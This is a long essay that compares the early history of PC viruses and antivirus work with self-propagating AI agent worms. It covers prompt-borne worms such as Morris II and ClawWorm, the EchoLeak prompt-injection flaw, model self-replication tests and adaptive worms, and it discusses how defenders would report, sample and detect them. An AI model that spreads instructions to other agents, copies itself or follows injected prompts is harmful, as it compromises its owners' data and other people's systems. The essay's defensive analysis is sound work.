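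The best-known doubter was Peter Norton, whose utility programs many PC owners used to examine and repair their disks. Solomon recalls him calling viruses an urban legend. Online Today quoted the remark on 10 April 1988 from an interview with Insight, a general-interest magazine: "It's like the story of alligators in the sewers of New York." Everyone knew about them, Norton said, but no one had ever seen them. Highland was by then using programs such as Norton's to search disks for viruses. In December 1990 the software company Symantec launched an antivirus product under Norton's name.

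Don Watkins, who ran CompuServe's forums for IBM users, told Insight that he worried more about being hit by a meteor than about viruses. He said that his job kept him in touch with tens of thousands of people and that he had never spoken to one with first-hand experience of a virus. Shapiro, who did have such experience, also thought the problem had been "completely hyped out of proportion". Shapiro disputed the size of the problem, whereas Norton and Brunvand doubted that viruses were circulating at all.

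The doubters had reason to distrust what they read. Time pointed out that security consultants charging $100 an hour or more and competing computer magazines stood to gain from alarm. In March 1988 a contributor to *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (1988), an online forum about the dangers of computing, was already asking whether the antivirus business was "This Generation's Snake-Oil?" McLellan's article contained serious errors. It described the Hebrew University virus as an apparent political protest, and McLellan later admitted to Radai that he had assumed too much. It also said Highland had reported a $2,000 ransom demand in Brain, but Highland denied having reported one.

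When 13 May 1988 passed without early reports of damage, a computer manager at the University of North Carolina compared viruses to the bogeyman. Experts in Jerusalem thought most users had received the warning in time. An outside observer could not easily tell from the lack of reports whether the warning had worked or had been a false alarm. Iris, an Israeli software company, had sold 4,000 copies of an antivirus program before that day, and its president estimated that 30% of its 6,000 customers had had the virus. He was selling antivirus software, so the figure may be high.

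### Whether doubt was reasonable

Spafford and colleagues counted one new PC virus in 1986, five in 1987, five in 1988 and ten in 1989 up to August. By this count, at least six PC viruses existed when Norton gave his interview, besides those for other computers. They left out minor variants, which added another 57 by August 1989.

At the end of 1988, these figures would not have shown a sceptic that the problem was growing. The dates are also uncertain. Solomon says three of the 1988 viruses were written in 1987, which would change the sequence to one, eight, two and ten and make 1988 look even quieter. Donn Parker, a computer-crime researcher at SRI International, thought in early 1988 that viruses might be too difficult to write and that interest would die away. His forecast was defensible until 1989, when new viruses appeared at a rate of about 17 a year, more than three times the 1988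 figure.

But the number of different viruses is a poor measure of how many machines have one. In 1988 few people were writing new viruses, but the existing ones were spreading. Watkins's experience was better evidence of how common infections were. If each of, say, 20,000 users would have told him about meeting a virus, then hearing from none would make it unlikely that more than about one in 6,700 had met one. That assumption is weak, because users could not have told him about a virus they didn't know they had. An engineer at the Providence Journal-Bulletin, a Rhode Island newspaper, who said he had never thought he would see a virus, discovered Brain on the paper's PCs in May 1988 only after a reporter's disk failed.

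It was therefore reasonable in early 1988 to doubt that viruses were common, and to doubt most of the numbers in print, but not to deny that viruses existed, since at least three universities and a CompuServe forum had examined copies. Sceptics elsewhere, however, had no easy way to see one. Thompson remembered that nobody believed in viruses until they got one. Some prominent people did change their minds in this way, including Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, who was convinced after some of his associates caught a virus.

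### Recognition today

Researchers have demonstrated self-propagating AI agent software before any known outbreak. Universities, the research group Palisade and the AI company Anthropic have built such software and published the results, which news outlets quickly reported. Anyone who reports an AI worm now can therefore point to working examples. This is an improvement on 1984, when administrators stopped Cohen's tests and few people outside the field heard of them.

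People may still fail to recognise something they knew was possible when it happens. Cohen's experiments also came before Brain, and they directed attention to shared computers when the trouble was about to start on PCs. Today's experiments could mislead in the same way if the first outbreak uses a route that nobody has tested.

A real case could also be hard to identify. The owner of an agent with a prompt-borne worm might mistake the agent's odd behaviour for an ordinary language model error, much as Apple II users could mistake Elk Cloner's effects for a hardware fault. The worm's wording may change as it spreads, so two victims might not realise they had the same worm. An adaptive worm can attack each machine differently, so its victims might report what look like unrelated break-ins.

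The PC years suggest that one warning sign would be investigators dismissing incidents as test artefacts. Almost all known self-copying by AI agents has happened in tests, so this explanation will often be right, and people may accept it too readily. Before closing a case, investigators should be able to name the test that started the program and show that no copy left the test network. A narrow search can miss copies, as Thompson nearly missed the Brain virus by checking only the hard drive.

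Silence from victims would be another warning sign. If news of incidents comes mainly from consultants and unnamed sources, as it did in January 1988, companies probably see more risk in speaking than in keeping quiet. Refusing to keep activity logs, or to let outsiders examine them, should cause the same concern as it did in Cohen's case.

How people discover each case also matters. If they find worms only when one crashes a machine or fills a disk, they are probably missing the ones that work properly. Investigators can check this by comparing the date of the first report with the earliest trace of the worm in the logs. For the Brain virus, the gap was at least a year. When an expert says that nobody has seen such a worm in the wild, it is useful to ask who has been looking, on which machines, and whether their methods would have found one.

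## Sharing reports, samples and names

People responding to a self-copying program need a place to report it, a way to pass samples to those who can analyse them, and one name for each program so that everyone knows which one is meant. Users of IBM PCs had none of these when the Brain virus appeared in 1986. An open mailing list for reports began in April 1988, closed exchanges of samples formed around 1990, and a common naming method followed in 1991.

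The first issue of the journal Virus Bulletin (1989) describes a firm that got help with a virus because its client happened to know the right person. The firm, a British printer with fifteen employees, let the client install a graphics program on its Macintoshes, which then would not start. It called the client, who called a friend at a nearby polytechnic. The friend recognised the nVIR virus and supplied a program to remove it. Everything worked again, but a service engineer later tried a different program and found that the system was still infected.

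### Open lists and bulletin boards

In early 1988, people with access to academic networks could send virus reports to the RISKS forum, but its moderator, Peter Neumann, could not keep up. In the RISKS Digest of 27 March, he complained about the backlog, said he would be in meetings all week and asked for only "the REALLY GOOD STUFF".

Kenneth van Wyk started VIRUS-L, a mailing list about computer viruses, at Lehigh University on 21 April 1988, according to his *Frequently Asked Questions on VIRUS-L/comp.virus* (1992). An outbreak at Lehigh about five months earlier had prompted it. The list ran on a university computer, and joining took one email. Harper (1990), in *BIOBIT*, a newsletter for biologists, reprints the introduction that van Wyk sent to newcomers. At first nobody checked messages before they went out. Only subscribers could post, but anyone could fetch the logs and a small collection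 of antivirus programs. By 5 May the collection included a program against the Brain virus. Van Wyk banned advertising and personal attacks, and wrote that the press already took care of the hype.

By late 1992 van Wyk was approving each message and had forbidden requests for viruses. He also ran VALERT-L, a separate list for warnings only, which he monitored during American business hours. At other times, anyone with an urgent warning had to post it and then phone the hotline of CERT, an emergency team, to have him paged. Warnings could still spread slowly after they were posted. One sent to VALERT-L on 4 May 1992 appeared on a mailing list about public-access computer systems on 8 May, after a user identified only as LBA002 forwarded it (LBA002, 1992, *Virus Warning*).

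VIRUS-L could not reach people without network access, probably including the printing firm. It also couldn't settle factual questions. Van Wyk's guide warned readers that nearly all information about viruses was "highly subjective", because there was no accepted way to name them or standard way to test for them.

Many home users relied instead on bulletin boards, computers that they dialled by telephone to exchange messages and files. There were about 3,000 in the United States, and Time reported in September 1988 that many had suffered some kind of infection. A board's operator could delete a file only from that board. When CompuServe removed the Macintosh peace virus in February 1988, its forum administrator asked members to alert any other board where they had put the file. GEnie, a rival service, removed the file a day later. By then, according to CompuServe Magazine's *Virus History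 Timeline* (1990), about 200 people had downloaded it from GEnie, five times as many as from CompuServe.

The Dirty Dozen, a text file that Tom Neff started and Eric Newhouse maintained, was the closest thing the bulletin boards had to a shared record. It listed pirated or altered programs that had turned up on the boards, and by the summer of 1988 it described almost 50 destructive ones. Newhouse wanted it to be a clearing house. It was more useful against Trojan horses than against viruses, because a virus could have spread to other programs by the time anyone read the list.

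### A trade group, a university and a journal

By November 1988, software companies had their own association, the Computer Virus Industry Association. John McAfee directed it from Santa Clara, California, and its members were 11 companies that sold antivirus programs. McAfee estimated that the internet worm of that month caused $97 million in damage and called the figure very conservative, according to Associated Press' *Damage From Computer Virus Set at $97 Million*. A Cornell University inquiry dismissed the association's figure as "grossly exaggerated and self-serving", and most knowledgeable observers accepted Eugene Spafford's estimate of $200,000, according to Virus Bulletin. The association could speak for an industry, but its members profited from alarm, so it was badly placed to collect reports neutrally.

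Some people even suspected vendors of spreading viruses to sell their products. The first issue of Virus Bulletin repeats a story an Israeli consultant told at a conference about a company whose customers showed little interest in its antivirus program. The company supposedly then sent them a demonstration disk containing a hidden virus, and they soon called to ask for the program. The story is second-hand and names no company, so it is poor evidence that this happened.

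The Virus Test Center at the University of Hamburg sold no products. Klaus Brunnstein, a professor there, learned of the virus threat from the Jerusalem virus in 1987 and converted his minicomputer laboratory into the centre in 1988. The University of Hamburg's *Prof. em. Dr. Klaus Brunnstein* also dates its founding to 1988. In an interview in Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (1996), he said that antivirus companies paid nothing towards its work and that the university's money was "rather meagre". Students learned to take programs apart by working on viruses. The centre published its findings free of charge in the Computer Virus Catalog, which covered five kinds of computer system. In 1992 van Wyk's guide still described the catalogue's DOS section as "quite incomplete", although viruses were multiplying fastest on DOS.

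The first issue of Virus Bulletin is dated July 1989, though Kaspersky's *Year 1989* puts the journal's founding in April and says that Sophos, a British antivirus company, sponsored it. Edward Wilding edited the journal, and Jan Hruska of Sophos was among his advisers. A year's subscription cost £195 in Britain and $395 in the United States, and the publisher supplied the journal only to "qualified subscribers". Subscribers got a table of the known PC viruses, which listed each virus's various names and a pattern of bytes to search for with an ordinary disk utility.

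These patterns let people recognise a virus without having a sample of it. Solomon recalls that by 1990 many antivirus vendors had stopped extracting their own patterns and took them from Virus Bulletin, IBM's scanner or a competitor's product. Copying patterns stopped working against a new kind of virus that encrypted itself differently in each copy. The first few of these viruses had no fixed pattern longer than two bytes, which is far too short to search for, so a vendor needed a sample and somebody able to analyse it.

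### Who could be trusted with a sample

A sample of a virus is a working virus, and publishing its code gives readers instructions for making more. Ralf Burger, a German programmer, printed a disassembly of the Vienna virus in a book, with a few changes to make it less infectious. Mark Washburn, an American, used it to write the first virus that varied its encryption. Another virus in the book became the basis of one called 405. In 1990 people began to trade viruses openly on a bulletin board in Bulgaria. Anyone who uploaded a virus could download one, and anyone who uploaded a new virus got full access, which rewarded people for writing more.

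In February 1990 somebody accidentally sent out the Tenbyte virus over VALERT-L, a mailing list for virus warnings. Virus Bulletin titled its report "Worldwide Distribution Within Hours".

Researchers who wanted to exchange samples therefore formed a closed circle. CARO, the Computer Antivirus Research Organization, began on 10 December 1990 with fewer than ten members and had nearly 30 by 1994. Fridrik Skulason, a founding member, describes it in *CARO* (1994) as a group of friends who drank beer, ate in Chinese restaurants and talked about viruses. The group charged no fees and had no charter. When members met, one of them brought a portable server, and the others plugged in their laptops, uploaded the samples they had recently received and downloaded the rest.

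Any CARO member could veto a candidate, and a candidate also failed if too many members abstained, which usually happened to people few members knew. CARO rejected virus writers without discussion, along with anyone who only wanted to collect viruses. People joined as individuals, so a researcher who changed employers stayed a member and the old employer could not send a replacement. Skulason noted that companies' marketing departments did not always like their technical staff drinking with the competition. CRN's *Early Days On The Antivirus Front* also describes the early researchers as mostly competitors, nearly all of whom cooperated.

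Each CARO member kept a separate virus collection, and there was never a common one. Skulason thought the best was probably that of Vesselin Bontchev, who joined the Hamburg centre in 1990. Bontchev's *Analysis and Maintenance of a Clean Virus Library* explains that a well-ordered collection was necessary for testing antivirus programs and comparing notes with other researchers. Maintaining one took a great deal of work.

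EICAR, the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, was founded in Hamburg in the same month as CARO. Solomon says that antivirus researchers had realised they needed to be at least as organised as the virus writers. EICAR is a non-profit association. Its statutes open membership to any person or organisation and describe it as a "central depository of research material". In its early years, this openness made it difficult for EICAR to act as a depository. When Burger planned to attend a meeting in Brussels in 1991, Virus Bulletin warned that researchers would probably stop passing code to one another if they suspected he might be involved. Although EICAR could not make its members trust each other with samples, it could bring researchers, vendors and officials together and press the authorities to prosecute virus writers.

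Bontchev later described a drawback of the closed circle. Suppose a few trusted people hold a reference collection, and an outsider sends them a new virus but gets back only a name. Competitors with access to the collection can start work on detecting the virus while its discoverer is still waiting. But if the trusted people admit anyone who claims to be a researcher, the collection will soon be on the virus-trading sites. Bontchev saw no solution without a tool that could describe a sample well enough to make sharing it unnecessary.

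Such a tool later existed for macro viruses in Microsoft Office documents. Several antivirus companies supplied components for it, each of which extracted the data its company needed to detect and remove a given virus. Researchers could then post the data to a mailing list without sharing the infected document, which might be confidential. Nobody built an equally good tool for other kinds of malicious software.

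Antivirus researchers used both open and closed channels. Bontchev posted so often to VIRUS-L that people called it "Vesselin-L", but he exchanged samples through CARO. This worked reasonably well because most users needed only a warning and a byte pattern, and only the people writing detection programs needed the code. Skulason, who was a founder of CARO and so not a neutral judge, believed that it lasted because it was informal, and pointed to a rival body that fell apart on the day it was formed. CARO also produced a system for naming viruses, which outlasted the group's social gatherings.

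### One virus with five names

Bontchev tells of a user whose scanners reported the same virus under five names (Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish). She thought her computer had five viruses. When she removed one and the other scanners no longer found anything, she concluded that the remaining viruses had noticed the death of their friend and were hiding.

Users could lose time because scanners didn't name viruses consistently. If someone asked an expert what a virus did and gave only the name from a scanner, the expert couldn't safely answer, since another scanner might use that name for a different virus. The expert needed a sample, but public forums discouraged people from sending them, and an infected file might contain company secrets. A company might have its machines switched off while it waited to hear what damage to expect.

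Names multiplied because researchers in different places found the same virus independently and named it differently. Some people called the Cascade virus Falling Letters because it makes letters fall down the screen, but another virus has the same effect. Others named viruses by the number of bytes they add to a program, but Cascade and one of the Phoenix viruses both add 1,701. Naming viruses after places worked for Lehigh and Jerusalem, when there were few viruses and news of a virus spread faster than the virus itself.

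In 1991 Bontchev, Skulason and Solomon drew up a virus naming scheme for CARO. The scheme groups viruses into families by the similarity of their code and names each variant within its family. In Win32/MyDoom.BQ, for example, Win32 is the platform, MyDoom the family and BQ the variant.

The scheme specifies how to build a name, but not which name a particular program should have. Two companies could follow the rules and still call the same virus MyDoom.BQ and MyDoom.ED. For several years the three men met at conferences and decided the names one by one, but they gave up once there were more than about 10,000 known programs. CARO couldn't make companies use the names it chose, and Bontchev admitted that many members could not impose a name even on their own employer. Correcting a name was also expensive once it had appeared in press releases and manuals.

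A later project, CME, assigned common identifiers to high-profile malicious programs, but Zeltser's *Malware naming approaches* notes that it is no longer active. CARO's naming format has lasted much better than agreement on the names themselves. Microsoft's *Malware naming* says the company still follows the format.

### Where to report an AI agent

In his 1996 interview, Brunnstein expected worms to become a greater threat once software to "autonomously distribute intelligent agents" was widely available. He meant small programs in languages such as Java, not language models. Someone who finds an AI agent passing on strange instructions today has more places to report it than a PC user with a virus had in 1987, but the established places were set up for other purposes.

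The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which has been open to the public since 2020 and held more than 1,000 incidents by 2025. Anyone can submit a case in which an AI system, including an AI agent, harmed somebody or nearly did, but the editors work mainly from published reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers cases automatically from the news. Neither is likely to learn of an infection that a company has kept secret, and secrecy among victims was a large part of the problem with PC viruses.

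MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One of its few dozen case studies is Morris II, the laboratory worm that spread among email assistants. ATLAS also lists the general technique as "LLM Prompt Self-Replication". So at least one public list includes a self-propagating AI program by name, but MITRE classes Morris II as an exercise by researchers, since nobody has reported the worm spreading among ordinary users.

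Flaws in agent software can go on the CVE list, which MITRE also runs with US government funding. The list assigns standard ID numbers to publicly known security flaws. In 2025, for instance, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak got a CVE number. The flaw allowed an email to make the assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything. People can use a CVE number to identify which flaw needs fixing, but not which worm is exploiting it, because many worms can use the same flaw. An adaptive worm can also use dozens of different flaws, so CVE numbers alone would not be enough to link its attacks to each other.

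Some reports are also shared only within closed groups. In October 2024 MITRE started a scheme through which companies can exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. Anyone can submit a report, and organisations that do so become candidates for membership. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and flaws. Unlike CARO's members, the Forum's are companies, so their lawyers have a say in what they share. The US government's AI plan of July 2025 also called for an information-sharing centre for AI security.

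An independent researcher or the owner of a single infected agent would probably not belong to any of these circles. A responder can test how quickly outsiders' reports get through by sending a harmless practice report from outside and timing how long it takes to reach somebody who could block the worm.

### What a sample of an AI worm would contain

A floppy disk infected with Brain was a complete sample, because anyone with an IBM PC could boot from it and see the virus do what it had done on the victim's machine. The text of a prompt-borne worm is only part of a sample, since its effect on an agent depends on the model, the agent program, the agent's memory and the tools the agent can use.

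In the ClawWorm experiments, changing only the language model cut the worm's success rate from 84% of trials to 40%. If an analyst tests the worm three times on the model with the 40% rate, and the trials are independent, all three will fail about one time in five (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). On the other model, this would happen about once in 250 times. An analyst who reports that a sample is harmless therefore needs to say which model they used and how many times they ran the test. At a 40% success rate, it takes nine or ten trials to be 99% sure of seeing the worm work at least once.

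A useful sample would include the worm's text or program, the agent's configuration files from before and after the infection, the exact versions of the agent and its model, a list of the agent's tools and permissions, and a record of at least one successful transmission. If a weight-carrying replicator uses a public model, the sample can identify the model by a checksum, a short number calculated from the model's files, instead of including it. For the largest model in Palisade's tests, this saves sending 119 gigabytes. But if an agent uses a model on a company's servers, the company may change or withdraw that model, and then nobody else can repeat the infection.

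The records are also spread among several parties, each of which sees one part of the chain. When an infected OpenClaw agent passes on a worm, the agent's owner has the configuration files, a chat service has the message, and the marketplace operator has any add-on package involved. If the model runs on a company's servers, that company has the requests. With an open-weight model on a stolen machine, the only record of the model's work may be on that machine, where a worm with administrator control can delete it.

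Victims will hesitate to hand over these records, because an agent's memory can contain private messages and passwords. A program like the macro-virus tool could run on the victim's computer and extract only the worm's text and the relevant settings. It would have to reliably distinguish the worm from the owner's instructions, which is harder when both are written in ordinary English.

An AI agent that reads a public incident report may follow the instructions in a worm quoted there, especially if its owner has told it to keep up with security news. The byte patterns that Virus Bulletin printed for finding viruses posed no such risk to readers' PCs. Open databases could publish a description and a checksum, and give the full text only to people who need to test against it. However, a checksum matches only exact copies, and a prompt-borne worm often changes its wording as it spreads.

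This also makes CARO's system hard to apply, because it sorts programs by how similar their code is. Investigators might do better to group cases by something that stays the same, such as the add-on package that carries the worm or the file where it is stored. Somebody would still have to decide which cases belong together and get others to accept the decision. ClawWorm, which has only existed in the laboratory, already has two names because its creators renamed it AgentWorm.

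## Building tools that detect and remove

Once researchers had a sample of a virus, someone had to write a program that ordinary users could run to find and remove the virus. For the IBM PC, this work began in 1987 with individuals who each dealt with a single virus. By 1991 large software companies were selling products that searched for hundreds.

### From single removers to products

In 1987 Bernd Fix, a German programmer, took apart the Vienna virus. Histories often credit him with the first documented removal of a virus that was circulating among users. Late that year Ross Greenberg, a New York programmer who specialised in communications software, read Kenneth van Wyk's warning about the Lehigh virus and wrote a program called Flushot. Greenberg told Virus Bulletin in 1995 that he had worked from what he was told about the virus. Flushot therefore did not search for the virus's code.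 It blocked suspicious actions by any program. So many people downloaded it and called him for help that he began charging about $14. (In his memoir *Early Days On The Antivirus Front*, Greenberg recalled that the first version protected against all 81 known viruses. Spafford and colleagues counted only six for the PC by the end of 1987, so he was probably thinking of a later version.)

The companies that began selling antivirus programs in 1988 were small, charged as little as $10 and found few customers, according to Solomon. People still found boot-sector viruses with ordinary disk utilities, and somebody wrote a one-off program for each outbreak of Cascade or Jerusalem. Late that year, an outbreak of Jerusalem kept dozens of people at a large financial institution busy for several days. Solomon concluded that such victims could easily clean up themselves if they had a decent detector,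 so his company wrote one and added some other tools.

IBM already had a scanner for its own use. It had taken viruses seriously since an outbreak of Cascade at its site in La Hulpe, Belgium, after which it had to warn customers that they might have caught the virus there. In the summer of 1989, press reports about a virus called Datacrime alarmed Dutch companies, and they asked IBM what it was doing about the threat. IBM sent its customers the scanner that September, with a covering letter, and many large companies checked their computers for the first time. Hardly any found Datacrime, but some found the more common viruses.

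| Product | Maker | Computer | First release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flushot | Ross Greenberg | IBM PC | late 1987 |
| VirusScan | McAfee | IBM PC | late 1987 or 1988 |
| Anti-Virus Kit | G Data | Atari ST | 1987 or 1988 |
| Anti-Virus Toolkit | S&S (Solomon) | IBM PC | end of 1988 |
| IBM's scanner | IBM | IBM PC | September 1989, to customers |
| Norton AntiVirus | Symantec | IBM PC | December 1990 |
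| Central Point Anti-Virus | Central Point | IBM PC | April 1991 |

G Data and McAfee both have a claim to the first commercial antivirus product, and the dates are too imprecise to show which came first. Some histories put the commercial launch of Solomon's toolkit in 1991. Solomon says most of the bigger companies that entered the market around then put their names on programs written by other firms, nearly all of them Israeli.

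### Three ways to detect a virus

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, published the clearest contemporary account of the methods. *A Guide to the Selection of Anti-Virus Tools and Techniques* (Polk and Bassham, 1992) compared what each kind of program could find and how often it was wrong.

A scanner searches every program file and boot sector for the signatures of known viruses. An analyst chooses each signature by studying a sample of the virus and picking one that should not occur in ordinary programs. Some scanners look only at the position where the virus would be, which reduces false alarms. Polk and Bassham estimated that an up-to-date scanner could reliably detect more than 95% of infections, since a small number of viruses caused nearly all of them. A scanner would normally miss a virus newer than its list, and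 could miss one like Brain that was already running and hiding itself. Users also tended to take "No virus detected" to mean that no virus was present.

A change detector works without information about specific viruses. It calculates a checksum for each program on a clean machine, stores the results, and later repeats the calculation. A virus has to alter something to spread, so a changed checksum may mean an infection. Polk and Bassham thought this method would detect every virus if people used it properly, though only after the virus had begun to spread. But some programs store their settings in their own files, which also changes the checksum, and an average user could not tell such a change from an infection. In 1992 the Starship virus got round change detectors by infecting programs only while someone was copying them from the hard disk to a floppy. The originals never changed, and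 the next computer recorded the infected copy as a new program.

Behaviour blockers such as Flushot stayed in memory and stopped a program when it tried something suspicious, like altering another program. They could catch a new virus if it used a familiar technique, but a virus on a PC could also bypass the blocker or switch it off. Legitimate programs did some of the same things as viruses and set off false alarms, and users who saw too many of these ignored the blocker.

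Greenberg still thought in 1995 that blockers were better, because scanners did "diddley-squat for unknowns". Scanners had won the market anyway. They were easy to use, seldom raised false alarms, and gave the user the name of the virus.

Polk and Bassham also tested an experimental fourth method, which examined a program's instructions for virus-like features without running it. It wrongly flagged 15% of clean programs and missed 8% of infected ones. At those rates, most alarms would be false when infections are rare. If 10 programs out of 1,000 were infected, the method would flag about 158 programs, of which only nine would be infected.

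Removing a virus was less reliable than finding it. The removal program had to reverse exactly what the virus had done, so it had to identify the variant. If it got the variant wrong, it could ruin the file or leave a slightly altered program that ran but might fail later. Some viruses overwrote part of the original program, which could then be restored only from a backup or the original disk. Polk and Bassham report that virus researchers generally disliked removal programs and discouraged their use.

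People also tried to prevent infection by copying the mark a virus left on infected disks. For instance, a program could write Brain's mark, 1234, on a clean disk so that Brain would not infect it. This worked against only a few viruses at a time, since their marks could overlap, and a virus writer could defeat it by changing the mark. According to a history of the field by Bitdefender, an antivirus company, vendors could not produce these "immunizers" quickly enough as viruses multiplied.

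### Why no program can detect every virus

Before any of these products existed, Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that a perfect detector was impossible. He assumed that one existed and derived a contradiction.

1. Suppose that a program D can examine any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write another program, C, that uses D to examine C itself.
3. If D answers "virus", C infects nothing. C is then not a virus, and D was wrong.
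4. If D answers "not a virus", C infects another program. C is then a virus, and D was wrong again.

D therefore cannot exist. Watching what a program does, instead of reading its code, doesn't avoid the problem. Cohen pointed out that a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, can legitimately compile a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by his definition. To tell harmful from harmless copying, a detector would have to judge the compiler's input, which leads back to the same contradiction.

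The proof only rules out a detector that gives the right answer for every possible program. It allows one that sometimes errs or gives no answer. A computer that runs only the programs on an approved list, for example, will never run C, but it will also block many harmless programs. Cohen noted that for any particular virus there is a method that can detect it, and that for any particular method there is a virus that can evade it. Solomon was unimpressed by the proof and wrote that nobody had ever thought a perfect detector was possible.

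Cohen also proved that no program can always tell whether two programs are versions of the same virus. If such a program existed, two versions could run it on themselves and then behave differently whenever it reported them equivalent. As a practical alternative, he suggested recording every user who had influenced a file. A user who appeared in the records of unusually many files might be spreading a virus. None of the systems he examined kept even the simplest record of this kind.

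### Late updates and self-changing viruses

Solomon counted 200 to 300 viruses in December 1990 and about 1,000 a year later, an increase of roughly two a day. Polk and Bassham warned that a scanner more than a few months old would miss most newly developed viruses. Vendors sent updates on floppy disks, and a company's staff had to install them on every PC. At the 1991 rate, a customer who received a disk every three months would be nearly 200 viruses behind when the next disk arrived.

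Microsoft included a virus scanner in MS-DOS 6.0 in March 1993, which gave many more people access to one. It recognised 1,234 viruses, while Solomon's count was approaching 3,000. The two counts may not be comparable, since Polk and Bassham explain that one scanner might divide the same set of viruses into 350 kinds and another into 900. To update Microsoft's scanner, users had to download files from a bulletin board and install them by hand.

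The delay did less harm than one might expect from these numbers. Most viruses never became common, and those that did, such as Form, usually spread slowly enough that an update mailed on disk could arrive first.

Antivirus companies were also short of people to analyse viruses. A researcher who spent a day on each virus could analyse about 250 a year, so the new viruses of 1991 would have occupied three people full time. Solomon thought there were only 10 to 15 first-class antivirus researchers in the world, and most companies had just one.

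From 1990, scanners also had to detect self-changing viruses such as Mark Washburn's 1260, which varied its encryption. The short routine that decrypted the virus had to stay unencrypted, but it varied too, leaving at most two fixed bytes to search for. In random data, a given two-byte sequence appears about once in 65,536 positions, so a scanner searching for it would flag roughly half of all clean 50,000-byte files. Program code isn't random, so the real rate would differ, but it would still be far too high. An ordinary signature of, say, 24 bytes would almost never match by chance.

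To detect such a virus, a vendor had to write a special test for whether the start of a file could be one of the possible decryption routines. Some vendors could not do this. According to Solomon, many products still missed Washburn's viruses two years after he published them.

Tequila, a Swiss virus, was the first self-changing virus to become widespread. Its author did not intend to release it, but a friend stole a copy and put it on the master disks of his own father, who sold software. It began spreading in April 1991. A few scanners detected it in May, but not all the major ones did so reliably until September. If 1,000 files are infected, a scanner that finds 99% of them leaves ten that can restart the outbreak. Solomon describes users who cleaned their disks repeatedly and saw fewer infections each time. They thought they were winning, but the virus survived in the copies their scanner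 could not recognise.

In January 1992 a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a component that other people could add to their viruses to make each copy look different. The better vendors quickly shipped detectors that caught 90% to 99% of copies, and later ones that caught them all. Once a scanner could recognise the engine, it could detect any virus that used it, so virus writers soon lost interest in the engine.

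Vendors found a more general answer in the emulator. *A Brief History Of Viral Time* (Greenberg, Network Computing, 2006) describes how the antivirus program simulates the first instructions of a suspicious file in a protected part of memory. If the file contains an encrypted virus, the simulated instructions decrypt it there, and the scanner can search the result for an ordinary signature without running the virus itself. By 1997 Steven White of IBM wanted to automate the analysts' work as well. In Scientific American's *When did the term 'computer virus' arise?*, he described plans for an "immune system" that would find, analyse and eliminate new viruses automatically.

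### Who tested the products

Antivirus companies earned more when people were frightened, and customers had little chance of checking what they bought. Greenberg said five television stations interviewed him about Datacrime, but only CNN broadcast his view that it was a non-problem. He thought media hype had made some vendors extraordinarily rich. Products sold for little profit could also cause trouble. The Dutch police sold a Datacrime detector for $1, then had to recall and replace it because it gave so many false alarms.

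NIST published its guide five years after the first antivirus products appeared, and did not rate any by name. A proper comparison needed a large, well-sorted collection of working viruses, and most people who had one worked for vendors. The University of Hamburg's centre and the journal Virus Bulletin both tested products, although the antivirus company Sophos sponsored the journal.

Testers also had to decide what to count. Vendors advertised how many thousands of viruses their products could detect, but a product could recognise thousands of rare viruses and miss a common one. In 1998, about ten years after the first commercial scanners, Virus Bulletin introduced the VB100 award for products that detected every virus on a list of those in circulation and raised no false alarm on a set of clean files.

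In the 1990s EICAR, the European antivirus association, published a test file that anyone could use safely. It is a program of 68 ordinary characters that a user can type into a text editor, and it only displays a message. Antivirus companies agreed to treat it as if it were a virus. A scanner that doesn't flag the file is switched off or badly configured, but the test doesn't measure how well a scanner detects real viruses.

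### Whether existing defences are enough

Scanners relied on the copies of a virus having something in common, and administrators benefited in a similar way when a worm had a fixed set of attacks. Guan and colleagues argue that an adaptive worm removes this benefit because it can look for another flaw whenever an administrator repairs one. The worm could also exploit a newly published flaw within hours, before most organisations had repaired it. Because it runs on stolen computers, each further infection costs the attacker nothing.

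Guan and colleagues still recommend patching, but want it to be faster and more automatic. The headline of Page's (2026) report on the worm, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, goes further than they do. Guan and colleagues also recommend segmenting networks and checking every access request. In their test network any machine could reach any other, which they call a worst case.

*Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) argues for existing defences. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, was answering vendors who say that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. He points out that attacks have been automatic for decades. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. A worm that has to wait for a language model is slow by comparison.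 Guan and colleagues agree, and report that their worm took about five days to reach half of its 33 machines, though they expect this time to shorten.

Hutchins also doubts that criminals need AI, because they already succeed with tools they can buy. He recalls that the industry spent weeks discussing PromptLock, supposedly the first ransomware to use AI, which turned out to be a university research project. He also cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, took over a simulated company network in only three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending it. Hutchins puts the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success and says a criminal could hire several people for that.

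His alternative is to deny attackers what they need. Windows can keep passwords in a protected area that an intruder cannot read, and can give every machine a different administrator password. Firewalls can stop office computers from contacting one another. When an alarm is almost certainly genuine, the network should disconnect the machine without waiting for a person or a language model. Intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes after first getting in to reach another machine or gain higher privileges, according to the security company CrowdStrike, but many organisations take days to agree on a response.

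A reply, flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, accepts these measures but disputes the evidence about criminals. Hutchins relies on his own access to criminals' systems, which outsiders cannot inspect. He also bases his cost estimate on a model that only about 40 approved organisations could use, when much cheaper models may be good enough. The reply cites logs published by the research group OALABS, in which an amateur in Addis Ababa used commercial AI agents to break into at least 14 companies. This case shows that some attackers use AI, but not how many. Sophos reports that the vast majority of the attacks it stops don't involve AI, but that the proportion that do is growing. Hutchins wrote in early September 2026, and his claim that AI attacks are extremely rare is the part of his case most likely to go out of date.

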